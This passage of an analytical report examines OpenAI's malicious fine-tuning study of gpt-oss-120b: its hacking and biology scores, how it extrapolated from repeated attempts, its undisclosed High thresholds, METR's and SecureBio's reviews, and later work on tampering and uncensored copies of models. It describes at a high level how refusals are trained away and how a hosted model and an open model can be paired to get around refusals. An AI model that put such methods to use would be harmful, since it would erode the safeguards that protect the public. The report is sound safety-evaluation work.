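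OpenAI also tried some other methods. In one, it trained gpt-oss to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3. Training on another model's writing can work badly when the style is unfamiliar, so OpenAI also tried having gpt-oss reword the solutions first. Neither version helped. In another method, gpt-oss proposed several next commands at every step and picked the best one, which produced only minor gains. Wallace and colleagues report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to the level of o3.

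### How much repeated attempts help

An attacker who fails can try again, so a test that allows one attempt per task would understate the risk. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

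Suppose a test has three challenges. The model solves the easy one in half of its attempts, the hard one in a tenth, and the third in none.

| Challenge | 1 attempt | 12 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (p = 0.5) | 50% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Hard (p = 0.1) | 10% | 72% | nearly 100% |
| Impossible (p = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average (pass@k) | 20% | 57% | 67% |

The model's score rises from 20% with one attempt to 57% with 12, mostly because of the hard challenge. More attempts cannot raise it above 67%.

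Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how many attempts gpt-oss would need to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted a curve to the scores they had, using a modified version of the formula:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the success rate of a single attempt across the whole set, and α (alpha) accounts for the similarity between repeated attempts. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but when it is smaller, later attempts tend to repeat earlier mistakes and add less. If p is 20% and α is 0.5, 16 attempts count as only four independent ones, because the square root of 16 is 4. The model would then solve 59% of the challenges in 16 attempts, compared with 97% if the attempts were independent. To reach 75%, it would need 39 attempts instead of seven.

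With the values that best fitted gpt-oss, the formula gives 367 attempts to reach 75%. Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate, and if they fitted the curve to the usual 16 runs per challenge, it extrapolates to more than 20 times the range of the data. The formula also assumes that the score will eventually approach 100%. If some professional challenges are impossible for gpt-oss, like the third one in the table, the true number could be far higher than 367, or gpt-oss could never reach 75%. Better tools or training could instead lower the number, since a small rise in the success rate of each attempt greatly reduces the number needed.

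It's also unclear why 75% is the right target. According to a chart caption in the same paper, 50% is professional human level and would take hundreds of attempts to reach, but OpenAI had no human baseline for these tests.

Making 367 attempts is easier on a private machine than on someone else's live system. An attacker looking for flaws in open-source software can download the code and test it privately, where failures waste only computing time and nobody else sees them. Wallace and colleagues accept that a well-funded attacker could make this many attempts offline. On someone else's live system, each failure risks setting off an alarm, so hundreds of attempts would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

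However, an attacker can find a flaw offline, after hundreds of failures, and then use it on a live system that runs the same software. An attacker willing to target any of a thousand companies can also try each one once, and even a low success rate would produce some victims. The figure of 367 is most relevant to an attacker who has one well-defended target and no copy of its software to practise on.

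### Two questions before release

OpenAI first tested the version of gpt-oss-120b that it planned to publish. The model fell below OpenAI's indicative thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, the three categories tracked by the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then asked two further questions because it was going to publish the weights.

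One question OpenAI considered was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach the High capability level of its Preparedness Framework in biology or cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews evidence under the framework, examined the results of the malicious fine-tuning and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. This was the case even with OpenAI's own training system, which the company describes as field-leading.

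Outsiders can follow the evidence for this conclusion but can't fully check the judgement. As METR pointed out, OpenAI has not published clear criteria for rating a model High, such as which expert baselines it would have to exceed. In cybersecurity, the model card compares pass@12 scores with unstated thresholds. The missing criteria probably matter less here than in biology, because it's hard to imagine a reasonable definition of High that a model could meet while failing every cyber range.

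OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, based on its comparison with three rival models in the biology tests.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models only in biology because that was where gpt-oss had shown the most capability. It did not publish cybersecurity scores for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen 3. Wallace and colleagues set out to learn whether gpt-oss advanced the frontier in both fields, but in cybersecurity they compared it only with o3, which is not an open-weight model. They still describe the marginal risk of the release as small, without distinguishing between biology and cybersecurity.

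For cybersecurity, the case for release rests almost entirely on absolute risk. gpt-oss is strong at programming for its size, and was quite possibly the best open-weight model for hacking when OpenAI released it. If it was as far below High as the cyber ranges suggest, that lead would have mattered little for catastrophic attacks. It could still have mattered for ordinary crime, which falls below the level of harm the framework is designed to catch.

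OpenAI fine-tuned only the larger of the two models for these tests. It released the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b, the same day, reasonably assuming that a weaker model of the same family would be less dangerous.

It isn't clear how much the results influenced the final decision. Wallace and colleagues say their paper does not determine the level of risk, which OpenAI decides in a broader process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. In the summary of the August 2025 version, they say the results contributed to the decision to release the model. In the summary of a later conference version, they no longer mention the decision and say instead that the results led them to believe the additional harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited.

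### Why OpenAI left out self-improvement

The framework's third category covers models that could speed up AI research, including research on making themselves more capable. To reach High, a model would have to help OpenAI's researchers, relative to how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in this category. Wallace and colleagues explain that the model was not close to High, and that its original training had already included many software engineering and research tasks, so they thought a little more training on such tasks would not help much.

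OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss model and a helpful-only version on tasks such as fixing problems in real software, reproducing code changes that OpenAI staff had made, and replicating published AI research from scratch. OpenAI reports that o3 and o4-mini scored highest on all the tasks, but the gaps were sometimes small. On the staff code changes, for example, gpt-oss came within two percentage points of o4-mini.

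The cybersecurity results offer some support for leaving out self-improvement. In cybersecurity, too, the model had already had extensive training in the general skills involved, and specialised training barely changed its score. But OpenAI tested this experimentally only for cybersecurity, and relied on the argument alone for self-improvement.

### Hacking ability since August 2025

OpenAI's cybersecurity scores are for models from August 2025 and are badly out of date as of late 2026. OpenAI's capture-the-flag results rose from 27% for GPT-5 that August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had reached 71.4% on the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks by May 2026. Open-weight models were behind but improving quickly. In June 2026, Risky Business'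 *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reported that they could not yet run fully automated hacking campaigns on request, but that skilled researchers were already using them to find software flaws.

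## What METR, SecureBio and other reviewers found

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its malicious fine-tuning method before it ran the final experiments on gpt-oss: the non-profits METR and SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI agents that break into computer systems. All three advised on the method, and SecureBio also tested a fine-tuned copy of the model. Kang had co-written a paper reporting that teams of AI agents could exploit software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Wallace and colleagues cite that paper as part of the evidence that more elaborate software around gpt-oss could have raised its hacking scores.

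### What the reviewers saw

The reviewers gave their advice without seeing how gpt-oss responded to malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI had tried an early version of the method on o4-mini, its hosted model of similar general ability. According to METR, OpenAI shared a draft of the paper with the o4-mini results, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of the fine-tuned o4-mini attempting the tests. Reviewers can use transcripts to find problems that aren't visible in scores, such as a model that knew the answer but refused to give it. The reviewers could also question the paper's authors in a session that OpenAI says lasted an hour.

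OpenAI's guidelines limited what the reviewers could usefully propose. A recommendation was in scope if it would draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add a test, was relevant to catastrophic risk, could be carried out within 14 business days, and used obtainable data. The time limit makes sense for a company that wants advice it can use before a launch, but it rules out slow experiments, even informative ones. For example, a study of whether novices get further in a real laboratory with the model's help would be hard to complete in three weeks, though the High threshold in biology depends on a closely related question.

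METR describes its review as intentionally narrow. It did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this kind of assessment a methodology review. Its reviewers can find weaknesses in an experiment's design, but they don't repeat the experiment, so they depend on the developer to run it well and report it accurately.

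### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked as urgent. METR published its own account in October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. It had made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. The table uses METR's figures and separates METR's urgent recommendations from the rest.

| Type of recommendation | Urgent, adopted | Other, adopted |
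|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more capability | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 (partly addressed) | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 5 of 6 | 3 of 11 |

METR writes that OpenAI indicated it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's own figures add up to eight. The difference probably comes from the request for clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI lists as done and METR considers only partly addressed.

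The totals are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made five between them. But OpenAI counted 12 urgent recommendations, and only six were METR's, which would leave six from the other two reviewers. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations, or counted some as urgent because a second reviewer had marked them so. The model card's main text also counts 11 changes, while its appendix describes ten. These discrepancies don't affect the safety case, but they make the headline figure of 11 out of 22 only a rough guide to how much advice OpenAI took.

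The most important changes were to the biology tests. METR had focused on ProtocolQA, the one earlier test on which o3 had not exceeded an expert baseline. OpenAI corrected that test, added related training data, and built a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench. Since o3 also scores below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, the case for placing o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss below High no longer depends on a single test.

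OpenAI also made smaller changes. It described who its human experts were and how it had calculated their scores. Its researchers checked the training settings with colleagues elsewhere in the company to get the best performance. They also reported refusal rates before and after "naughtification", apparently OpenAI's term for anti-refusal training.

In one case METR seems to have given OpenAI too much credit. It had asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about the computing power, expertise and data of attackers with few resources. METR counts this as done because the published paper defines a threat model, but the attacker in that model has a seven-figure budget. OpenAI says it left cost estimates for later. The helpful-only scores suggest what a poorer attacker could achieve, but the paper gives no estimate of the money or skill needed to reach them.

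METR may have been too strict in judging OpenAI's response to its request for plots of how scores change with extra computation. It credits OpenAI with only the majority-voting plot in biology, but the paper also plots the hacking score against the number of attempts. This fits OpenAI's statement that it added plots for both fields.

METR's post describes only its six urgent recommendations in detail. OpenAI ran two of the six additional tests that METR proposed, but readers can't tell what the other four would have measured.

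### Three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined

In the model card, OpenAI explains why it turned down three urgent recommendations. These probably came from SecureBio or Kang, because none matches an item on METR's list.

One reviewer wanted OpenAI to use best-of-N sampling, which keeps the best of several answers, on all its tests. OpenAI replied that it had tried this in some experiments and expected little benefit from repeating every test this way. That is a weak reason for leaving it out of a worst-case estimate, since Wallace and colleagues themselves say the method might have raised performance.

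Another recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the thresholds for High, on the grounds that it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and said that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. The decision mattered more than the appendix suggests, because without ProtocolQA, o3 would have exceeded an expert baseline on all the remaining earlier tests. OpenAI would then have had to call o3 High, find another reason not to, or rely entirely on a benchmark it had just built.

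The third proposal was to measure what an attacker could do with a hosted model and an open-weight model together. Suppose a hosted model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 30. If an open-weight model can correctly answer 12 of the refused questions, the attacker gets 72 correct answers from the pair. The open-weight model may be much weaker overall, so an ordinary comparison of the two models' scores would not show this 12-point gain.

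OpenAI answered that hosted models seldom refused the questions in its tests, apart from the long-form questions about biological threats, so the measurement would show little about real malicious tasks. That describes the tests fairly, but most of their questions are harmless stand-ins, and a hosted model would presumably refuse far more of the real malicious tasks. OpenAI could also have tried the comparison on the long-form questions, where models do refuse. The measurement looks more useful now than in 2025, because SecureBio has since reported that two hosted models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests.

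### The undisclosed thresholds

METR's main remaining objection is that OpenAI has not said what would qualify a model as High. METR had asked for clear criteria and a clear justification for them, but did not ask to judge whether the justification was right. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process and not on test results alone.

After reading the published paper, METR raised the matter again. OpenAI then said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

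Pre-registration means fixing a standard before seeing the results. Without it, a company that wanted to release a model could look at the scores and then set the threshold just above them. Pre-registration reassures outsiders only if someone outside the company can confirm what the threshold was and when the company set it. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and not revise them for each new model, but it accepts that this is difficult when developers add new tests. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

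OpenAI's two replies are also in some tension, because a threshold fixed in advance limits the discretion that a holistic process preserves. They are compatible if the thresholds are only one input to the decision, as OpenAI describes them in its framework. In that case, even if OpenAI published the thresholds, outsiders would not know exactly what it would do when a model crossed one.

The rule could determine whether gpt-oss counts as High. The fine-tuned model exceeded an expert baseline on two of the four internal biology tests and fell well short on the other two. It is clearly below High if a model has to match experts on every test, but may not be if two are enough. OpenAI has disclosed one indicative threshold, the 80th-percentile expert score on TroubleshootingBench. But it built that benchmark in response to the review, so it must have chosen the threshold late, even if it did so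 before running any models.

In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that developers had historically ignored the dangers of malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI instead set an absolute limit and also asked whether the release would make things substantially worse. Mowshowitz thought this was the right rule for anyone determined to publish weights, provided that different answers would have stopped the release. That condition is very hard to check because the thresholds are secret, so outsiders can't tell what score would have made gpt-oss fail.

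### SecureBio's tests of the fine-tuned model

SecureBio provided the only outside test results that OpenAI reported for a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues ran four of its question sets in partnership with it:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods.
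- The Virology Capabilities Test asks what has gone wrong in an experiment. Many of its questions include images, which gpt-oss can't process, so every model answered a text-only set of 101.
- World-Class Biology has 70 open questions that only a small number of specialists could answer. They may depend on rare knowledge or on predicting an unusual result.

Wallace and colleagues report that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored, on average, about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Their paper gives the individual scores in a chart. The table shows them in percent, as transcribed by the website Paper Notes.

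| Model | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-class biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, helpful-only | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| The same, with browsing | 38.2 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| The same, with browsing and biology data | 36.4 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 with browsing (stand-in) | 44.8 | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
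| o3, helpful-only, with browsing | not given | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

If Wallace and colleagues' chart shows these values, the fully fine-tuned model's lead of three to five points holds on three of the tests, but it trails by more than eight points on virology. Its average lead across all four tests is about one point. The virology gap is eight or nine questions and could be partly chance, but the small leads on the other tests are no more reliable. The results therefore support OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what open-weight models could already do, perhaps more strongly than the company's own summary does.

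The virology scores also complicate OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss was below High in absolute risk. That argument relied on the model's weakness at working out why an experiment had failed, and the virology test measures a version of that skill. Human experts average 22% on the full test with images, and every version of gpt-oss scored well above that. The comparison is loose because the models answered a different selection of questions, and choosing from listed answers is easier than diagnosing a fault unaided. Even so, the weakness OpenAI found may be due as much to the type of question as to poor troubleshooting in general.

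Fine-tuning seems to have lowered the virology score, from 42.2% with refusals removed to 36.4% after the full treatment. An attacker could keep several versions and use whichever was best for the task, so a worst-case estimate should take the highest score on each test. In virology, even the highest score is below DeepSeek's with browsing.

Wallace and colleagues used Deep Research, from the AI search company Perplexity, as a stand-in for R1-0528 with browsing because Perplexity's chief executive and a news article had implied that it combined DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Those sources date from January and February 2025, before R1-0528 existed, so the product may have been running an older model. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that the browsing software used for R1-0528 introduced some uncertainty.

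But browsing matters to the comparison. On the world-class biology questions, DeepSeek R1 scored 26.7% alone and the stand-in scored 43.1%. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 21 points higher than R1 but only five points higher than the stand-in. OpenAI's internal tests gave the rival models no browser, and these scores are some direct evidence of how much that could understate the rivals' abilities, at least on questions about rare knowledge.

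SecureBio also gave the model long biological design problems, tested it as an agent on challenges involving fragments and screening, and had people probe it by hand. OpenAI published an overall verdict from this work but no scores. According to the model card, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, which had not been fine-tuned, but showed less reliability and depth than o3.

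SecureBio's verdict sounds less favourable to gpt-oss than the paper's statement that it performed similarly to o3, but both can be true. The paper averages results across question sets, and gpt-oss did better than o3 on the pathogen questions but worse on the world-class biology ones. The model card covers the wider set of tasks, where a model has to stay accurate over a long piece of work. An attacker would need that kind of reliability, so SecureBio's verdict is more relevant for judging absolute risk.

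SecureBio finished its evaluation before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so it did not test them. OpenAI made those comparisons itself and concluded that both models were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The only outside support for the claim that gpt-oss did not advance the open-weight frontier therefore comes from the comparison with DeepSeek.

### How independent the reviews were

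Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR had to submit its post to OpenAI for review and approval before publishing. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it did make one material edit. The passage on how OpenAI had responded to the request for clear thresholds originally compared the published paper with an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it treats the content of drafts as confidential.

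The deleted text concerned METR's most serious criticism. Readers know that OpenAI's account of its criteria changed in some way between the draft and the published paper, but they can't tell whether it became clearer or vaguer. METR was open about the deletion, and companies have ordinary reasons to keep drafts private.

The timing also limited how much the review could help the public. On the day of the release, people could read OpenAI's summary of the advice it had received. METR published its objection about thresholds on 23 October 2025, months after the weights became available to download.

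The public learned of SecureBio's findings on gpt-oss through OpenAI's two documents, which describe them differently. SecureBio has since published its own report on a later OpenAI model. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives results for both the planned release and a "railfree" variant. For example, SecureBio reports that the variant found a way past certain systems for screening DNA orders, but that a malicious actor would find the method inconvenient in practice. A similar report on gpt-oss would have shown readers the tasks behind the verdict on reliability and depth.

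Kang's part in the review is the least clear. OpenAI's appendix does not attribute recommendations to individual reviewers, so it is unclear what Kang proposed or how much OpenAI accepted. Of the recommendations OpenAI says it adopted, the closest to Kang's field was a trial that had gpt-oss choose among several possible commands in hacking challenges. This setup was much simpler than the teams of agents in Kang's own research.

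The paper also passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, which accepted it as a poster for 2026. Acceptance is some evidence that other researchers found the method sound and useful. It doesn't mean they agreed that gpt-oss was below High, because Wallace and colleagues left that determination to OpenAI's internal process. Neither METR's post nor OpenAI's account of the other reviews includes a reviewer's endorsement of that determination.

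## What has happened to the gpt-oss estimate since release

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the most an attacker could do with gpt-oss, but their experiment only shows how far one team got. A better team might get further with the same weights, and it has no time limit because nobody can recall them. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the maximum because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did no further pre-training. They also warn that their benchmarks were noisy. Later research is relevant to most of these points, although nearly all of it used other models.

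### Independent tests of gpt-oss

As of December 2026, nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a study in which they trained gpt-oss to be dangerous in biology or hacking and measured the result, even though the model is popular. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put its downloads from Hugging Face at more than three million a month.

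OpenAI's experiment is hard to repeat. Wallace and colleagues kept the fine-tuned weights private and described the training only in outline, to avoid helping attackers. Several of their datasets and tests are internal to OpenAI, so an outside laboratory that ran its own version couldn't compare all its scores with the originals. A criminal group that did better than OpenAI would presumably not publish its results. The lack of a higher published score is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI reached the highest score possible.

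One prominent outside evaluation, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, used gpt-oss only as a point of comparison for judging DeepSeek. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones, including gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST, its parent agency. The evaluation was not designed to measure what hostile training could add to gpt-oss.

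### More training data

Training gpt-oss on OpenAI's 264 hacking challenges barely changed its score. Either the model's earlier training had left little for the challenges to add, as Wallace and colleagues thought, or there were too few challenges to make a difference.

A result from September 2026 favours the second explanation. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seven-person team used about 164,000 training examples to raise the scores of three open-weight models by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a test based on known flaws in real software, and by 10.49% on capture-the-flag challenges. The largest model has 122 billion parameters, close to gpt-oss-120b's 117 billion.

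The two training sets are measured in different units, since a model attempts each challenge many times during reinforcement learning. The averages also don't show how much the largest model gained. Even so, a small team got a clear improvement from recent models, whereas OpenAI could not distinguish its own improvement from chance.

Smaller models can also gain a lot. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen-3-14B's score on a set of capture-the-flag challenges from 72% to 86%. The model is about an eighth the size of gpt-oss. In another comparison, its successes rose from 5 to 17, slightly more than GPT-5's total. But a small model has more room to improve, so gpt-oss would probably have gained less from the same training.

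The closest evidence for biology comes from chemistry. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) found that fine-tuning could close about 40% of the gap in hazardous chemistry between an open model and a frontier one. For example, if the open model scored 40 and the frontier model 90, fine-tuning would raise the open model to about 60. The gains grew as frontier models improved. The experiments covered four older open models, but not gpt-oss.

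If that finding holds for gpt-oss, a worst-case estimate can become too low even though the model's weights have not changed since August 2025, because attackers could get more out of it as frontier models improve. How much more is a guess. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored 28% on ProtocolQA, where the expert baseline is 54%. If attackers closed 40% of the gap between it and a frontier model, the frontier model would have to score about 93% for gpt-oss to reach that baseline. Chemistry results may not carry over to ProtocolQA, but the calculation suggests that OpenAI had a fair amount of room for error on that test.

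### Better tools

OpenAI kept the software around gpt-oss simple in its tests. Three months before the release, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) had reported in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that attackers could raise a hacking agent's score by more than 40% relative to its starting score, using eight hours on a single high-end graphics processor and no outside help. An agent that solved 50% of the challenges would then solve at least 70%. At two dollars an hour, the computing would cost $16, whereas Wallace and colleagues had assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget.

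Wei and colleagues used InterCode CTF, a set of fairly easy challenges, and gains there may not carry over to the professional challenges on which gpt-oss struggled. Their broader argument is stronger. An attacker can usually tell at once whether a hacking attempt worked and use that signal to keep improving the agent, which a test of one fixed agent leaves out. They recommend setting a computing budget and measuring the best an attacker could do by using it in any way they chose.

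The same argument applies less well to biology, where testing a protocol can take weeks in a laboratory. The simple tools are therefore probably a bigger flaw in OpenAI's cybersecurity estimate than in its biology estimate. But the cybersecurity estimate had more room for error, because gpt-oss failed every cyber range without help.

### Restoring filtered knowledge

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original training data and never tested whether an attacker could put it back. Evidence from other models is mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes a study in which researchers fine-tuned a specialised biology model on the kind of data its developers had left out and recovered some of the missing ability. The review calls the result modest. That model was not a general language model like gpt-oss, and the researchers may not have tried as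 hard as an attacker would.

Casper and colleagues compared the research on filtering and found that removing a whole scientific field from the training data seems to build a lasting limit into a model, while removing a narrow topic does not. They count gpt-oss among the cases where filtering failed, since OpenAI's filtering made little measurable difference to the model's biology scores. They suspect that the details of how a developer filters matter a great deal. Developers seldom publish those details, including how much data they removed.

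Restoring the filtered documents would add little if the filter removed little that mattered. OpenAI's tests don't settle whether it did, because they mostly used harmless laboratory questions, which a model could answer well without the specific knowledge in those documents. Only an experiment that restored the documents would settle this, and OpenAI is best placed to run it because it knows what it removed.

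### Noisy benchmarks

Unlike the other limitations, noise could have made gpt-oss look either weaker or stronger than it was. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their margins of error are several percentage points wide, and that how the model compares with rivals and human experts varies from test to test.

OpenAI could easily have reduced some of this noise. The models answered only 52 of the 156 TroubleshootingBench questions, to match the experts, but OpenAI could have used all 156 to compare models with each other. For a score near 25%, that would shrink the margin of error due to the choice of questions from about 12 points to about 7. The improvement would be somewhat smaller if questions about the same protocol tend to be equally hard. No outside group seems to have repeated the biology comparison with more questions.

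### Removing refusals without losing ability

Later research supports OpenAI on one point. Wallace and colleagues found that they could remove gpt-oss's refusals without making it less capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, and news reports on the study in August 2026, including the University of Waterloo's, described the same result.

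They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were. They counted a tampered model only if its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth, for example from 45% to 40.5%. Within that limit, every model's score for harmful answers rose above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

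When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit on damage, one model became very compliant, but its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. A model in that state is of little use, and OpenAI had tuned its anti-refusal training to avoid this kind of damage.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Most of the hardening made little difference. The best of the five lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its general ability had already dropped from about 45% to 18% before any tampering.

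The news reports made the study sound broader than it was. All 21 models had at most 8 billion parameters, and gpt-oss was not among them. Hossain and colleagues also tried two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and found them about as easy to change, so there is little reason to expect size to protect a model. The study didn't measure whether the harmful answers were correct, so it can't replace OpenAI's measurement of ability. It does support testing a helpful-only version as the minimum before an open release.

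### How common modified models are

An attacker may not need to modify a model themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or with similar terms. According to AI Forensics, an organisation that investigates technology platforms, the site held over 2.9 million models that month, so about one in 450 had such a tag. The share among language models must be higher, because the total also includes models for images, speech and other purposes.

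Casper's earlier count was roughly 7,000, but the number hasn't necessarily fallen, because each count depends on which words the researcher searches for, and people can upload a modified model without labelling it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories from the same site and described a growing population of such models. It isn't clear how many of them derive from gpt-oss.

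Some of these models are popular. In an October 2026 listing on Hugging Face's *Models* page, one uncensored variant of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had 1.73 million downloads, nearly a quarter as many as the original. These figures include repeated downloads by automated systems, so they don't show how many people downloaded each model.

Most of those users probably don't intend to hurt anyone. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. Ready-made copies make skill less of a barrier, since downloading one takes no special skill. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing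 that criminals increasingly run malicious services on such models.

Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. In early October the company took down a model that its creator had marketed for offensive hacking, but Stokel-Walker found others with similar descriptions still available a month later. The company did not explain why it had removed one and not the others.

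In biology, gpt-oss's helpful-only scores were close to its worst-case scores, so if uncensored copies were widely shared, people who don't know how to train models would have access to most of the measured ability.

### Retraining by companies

The most dangerous version of gpt-oss could also come from someone who means no harm. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model and publishes the result. OpenAI's threat model did not cover such a company, and OpenAI had not asked METR to consider any actor with more resources than the attacker OpenAI assumed.

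Such a company could do more than the attacker OpenAI imagined. It might spend more than a few million dollars, hire specialists openly, and train on years of its own laboratory records, a kind of data OpenAI lacked. It might then release the model with its refusals intact and consider the release responsible. Someone else could remove the refusals at little cost and benefit from all the training the company had paid for.

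OpenAI's estimate covers a single attacker working alone within one budget. With an open model, many people who never meet can each add to the work, and none of them needs a seven-figure budget or bad intentions. Casper and colleagues describe this as a general feature of open-weight models, which are often modified several times in different countries, and say it makes responsibility for any harm difficult to assign.

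Specialised retraining for legitimate purposes is already common in security. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a Llama model adapted for cybersecurity work. Reinforcement learning raised its score by six points on a test of classifying software weaknesses and by almost ten on one about attack techniques, with only minor losses elsewhere. The tests mostly cover analysts' skills, and the model is far smaller than gpt-oss, so it illustrates the retraining process but not the danger.

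Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A company that adapted gpt-oss to its own field could therefore make the model more knowledgeable and, without meaning to, less likely to refuse harmful requests. The company might not notice unless it tested for both.

No biology company appears to have retrained gpt-oss on this scale and published the result. The cost is an obstacle, and a company starting now would probably choose a newer model.

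### How quickly the comparison aged

OpenAI made two claims about gpt-oss, and time has affected them differently. The claim about marginal risk, that the model added little to what attackers could already download, depended on the rival models available in August 2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones.

The change is best documented in cybersecurity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open models it tested through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly finds that GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, is as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

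AISI's tests included a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step, then stalled. A year earlier, gpt-oss had completed none of OpenAI's simpler scenarios unaided. The results aren't directly comparable, because AISI gives credit for each step and OpenAI counted only complete successes, but GLM-5.2's task was plainly harder.

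AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Unlike OpenAI with gpt-oss, it did not fine-tune them for hacking. The real gap between what an attacker could build from open weights and what closed models can do may therefore be narrower than four to seven months. AISI also warns against applying its findings to other fields, and there seems to be no comparable public series for biology.

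These newer models have probably reduced the marginal risk of gpt-oss. A skilled attacker choosing a model to fine-tune in late 2026 would have little reason to prefer it, so any underestimate of gpt-oss by OpenAI in 2025 matters less as stronger open models appear. An attacker with limited hardware might still have chosen gpt-oss over a much larger model like GLM-5.2, but newer small models are now alternatives.

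The claim about absolute risk, by contrast, can become less reliable over time. OpenAI's biology threshold and the model's weights are fixed, but training data, tools and techniques keep improving. These improvements can increase what an attacker could do with gpt-oss but not reduce it, so an estimate that was correct in August 2025 could become too low. OpenAI would need to repeat the test to find out, although it could no longer withdraw the model if the result changed.

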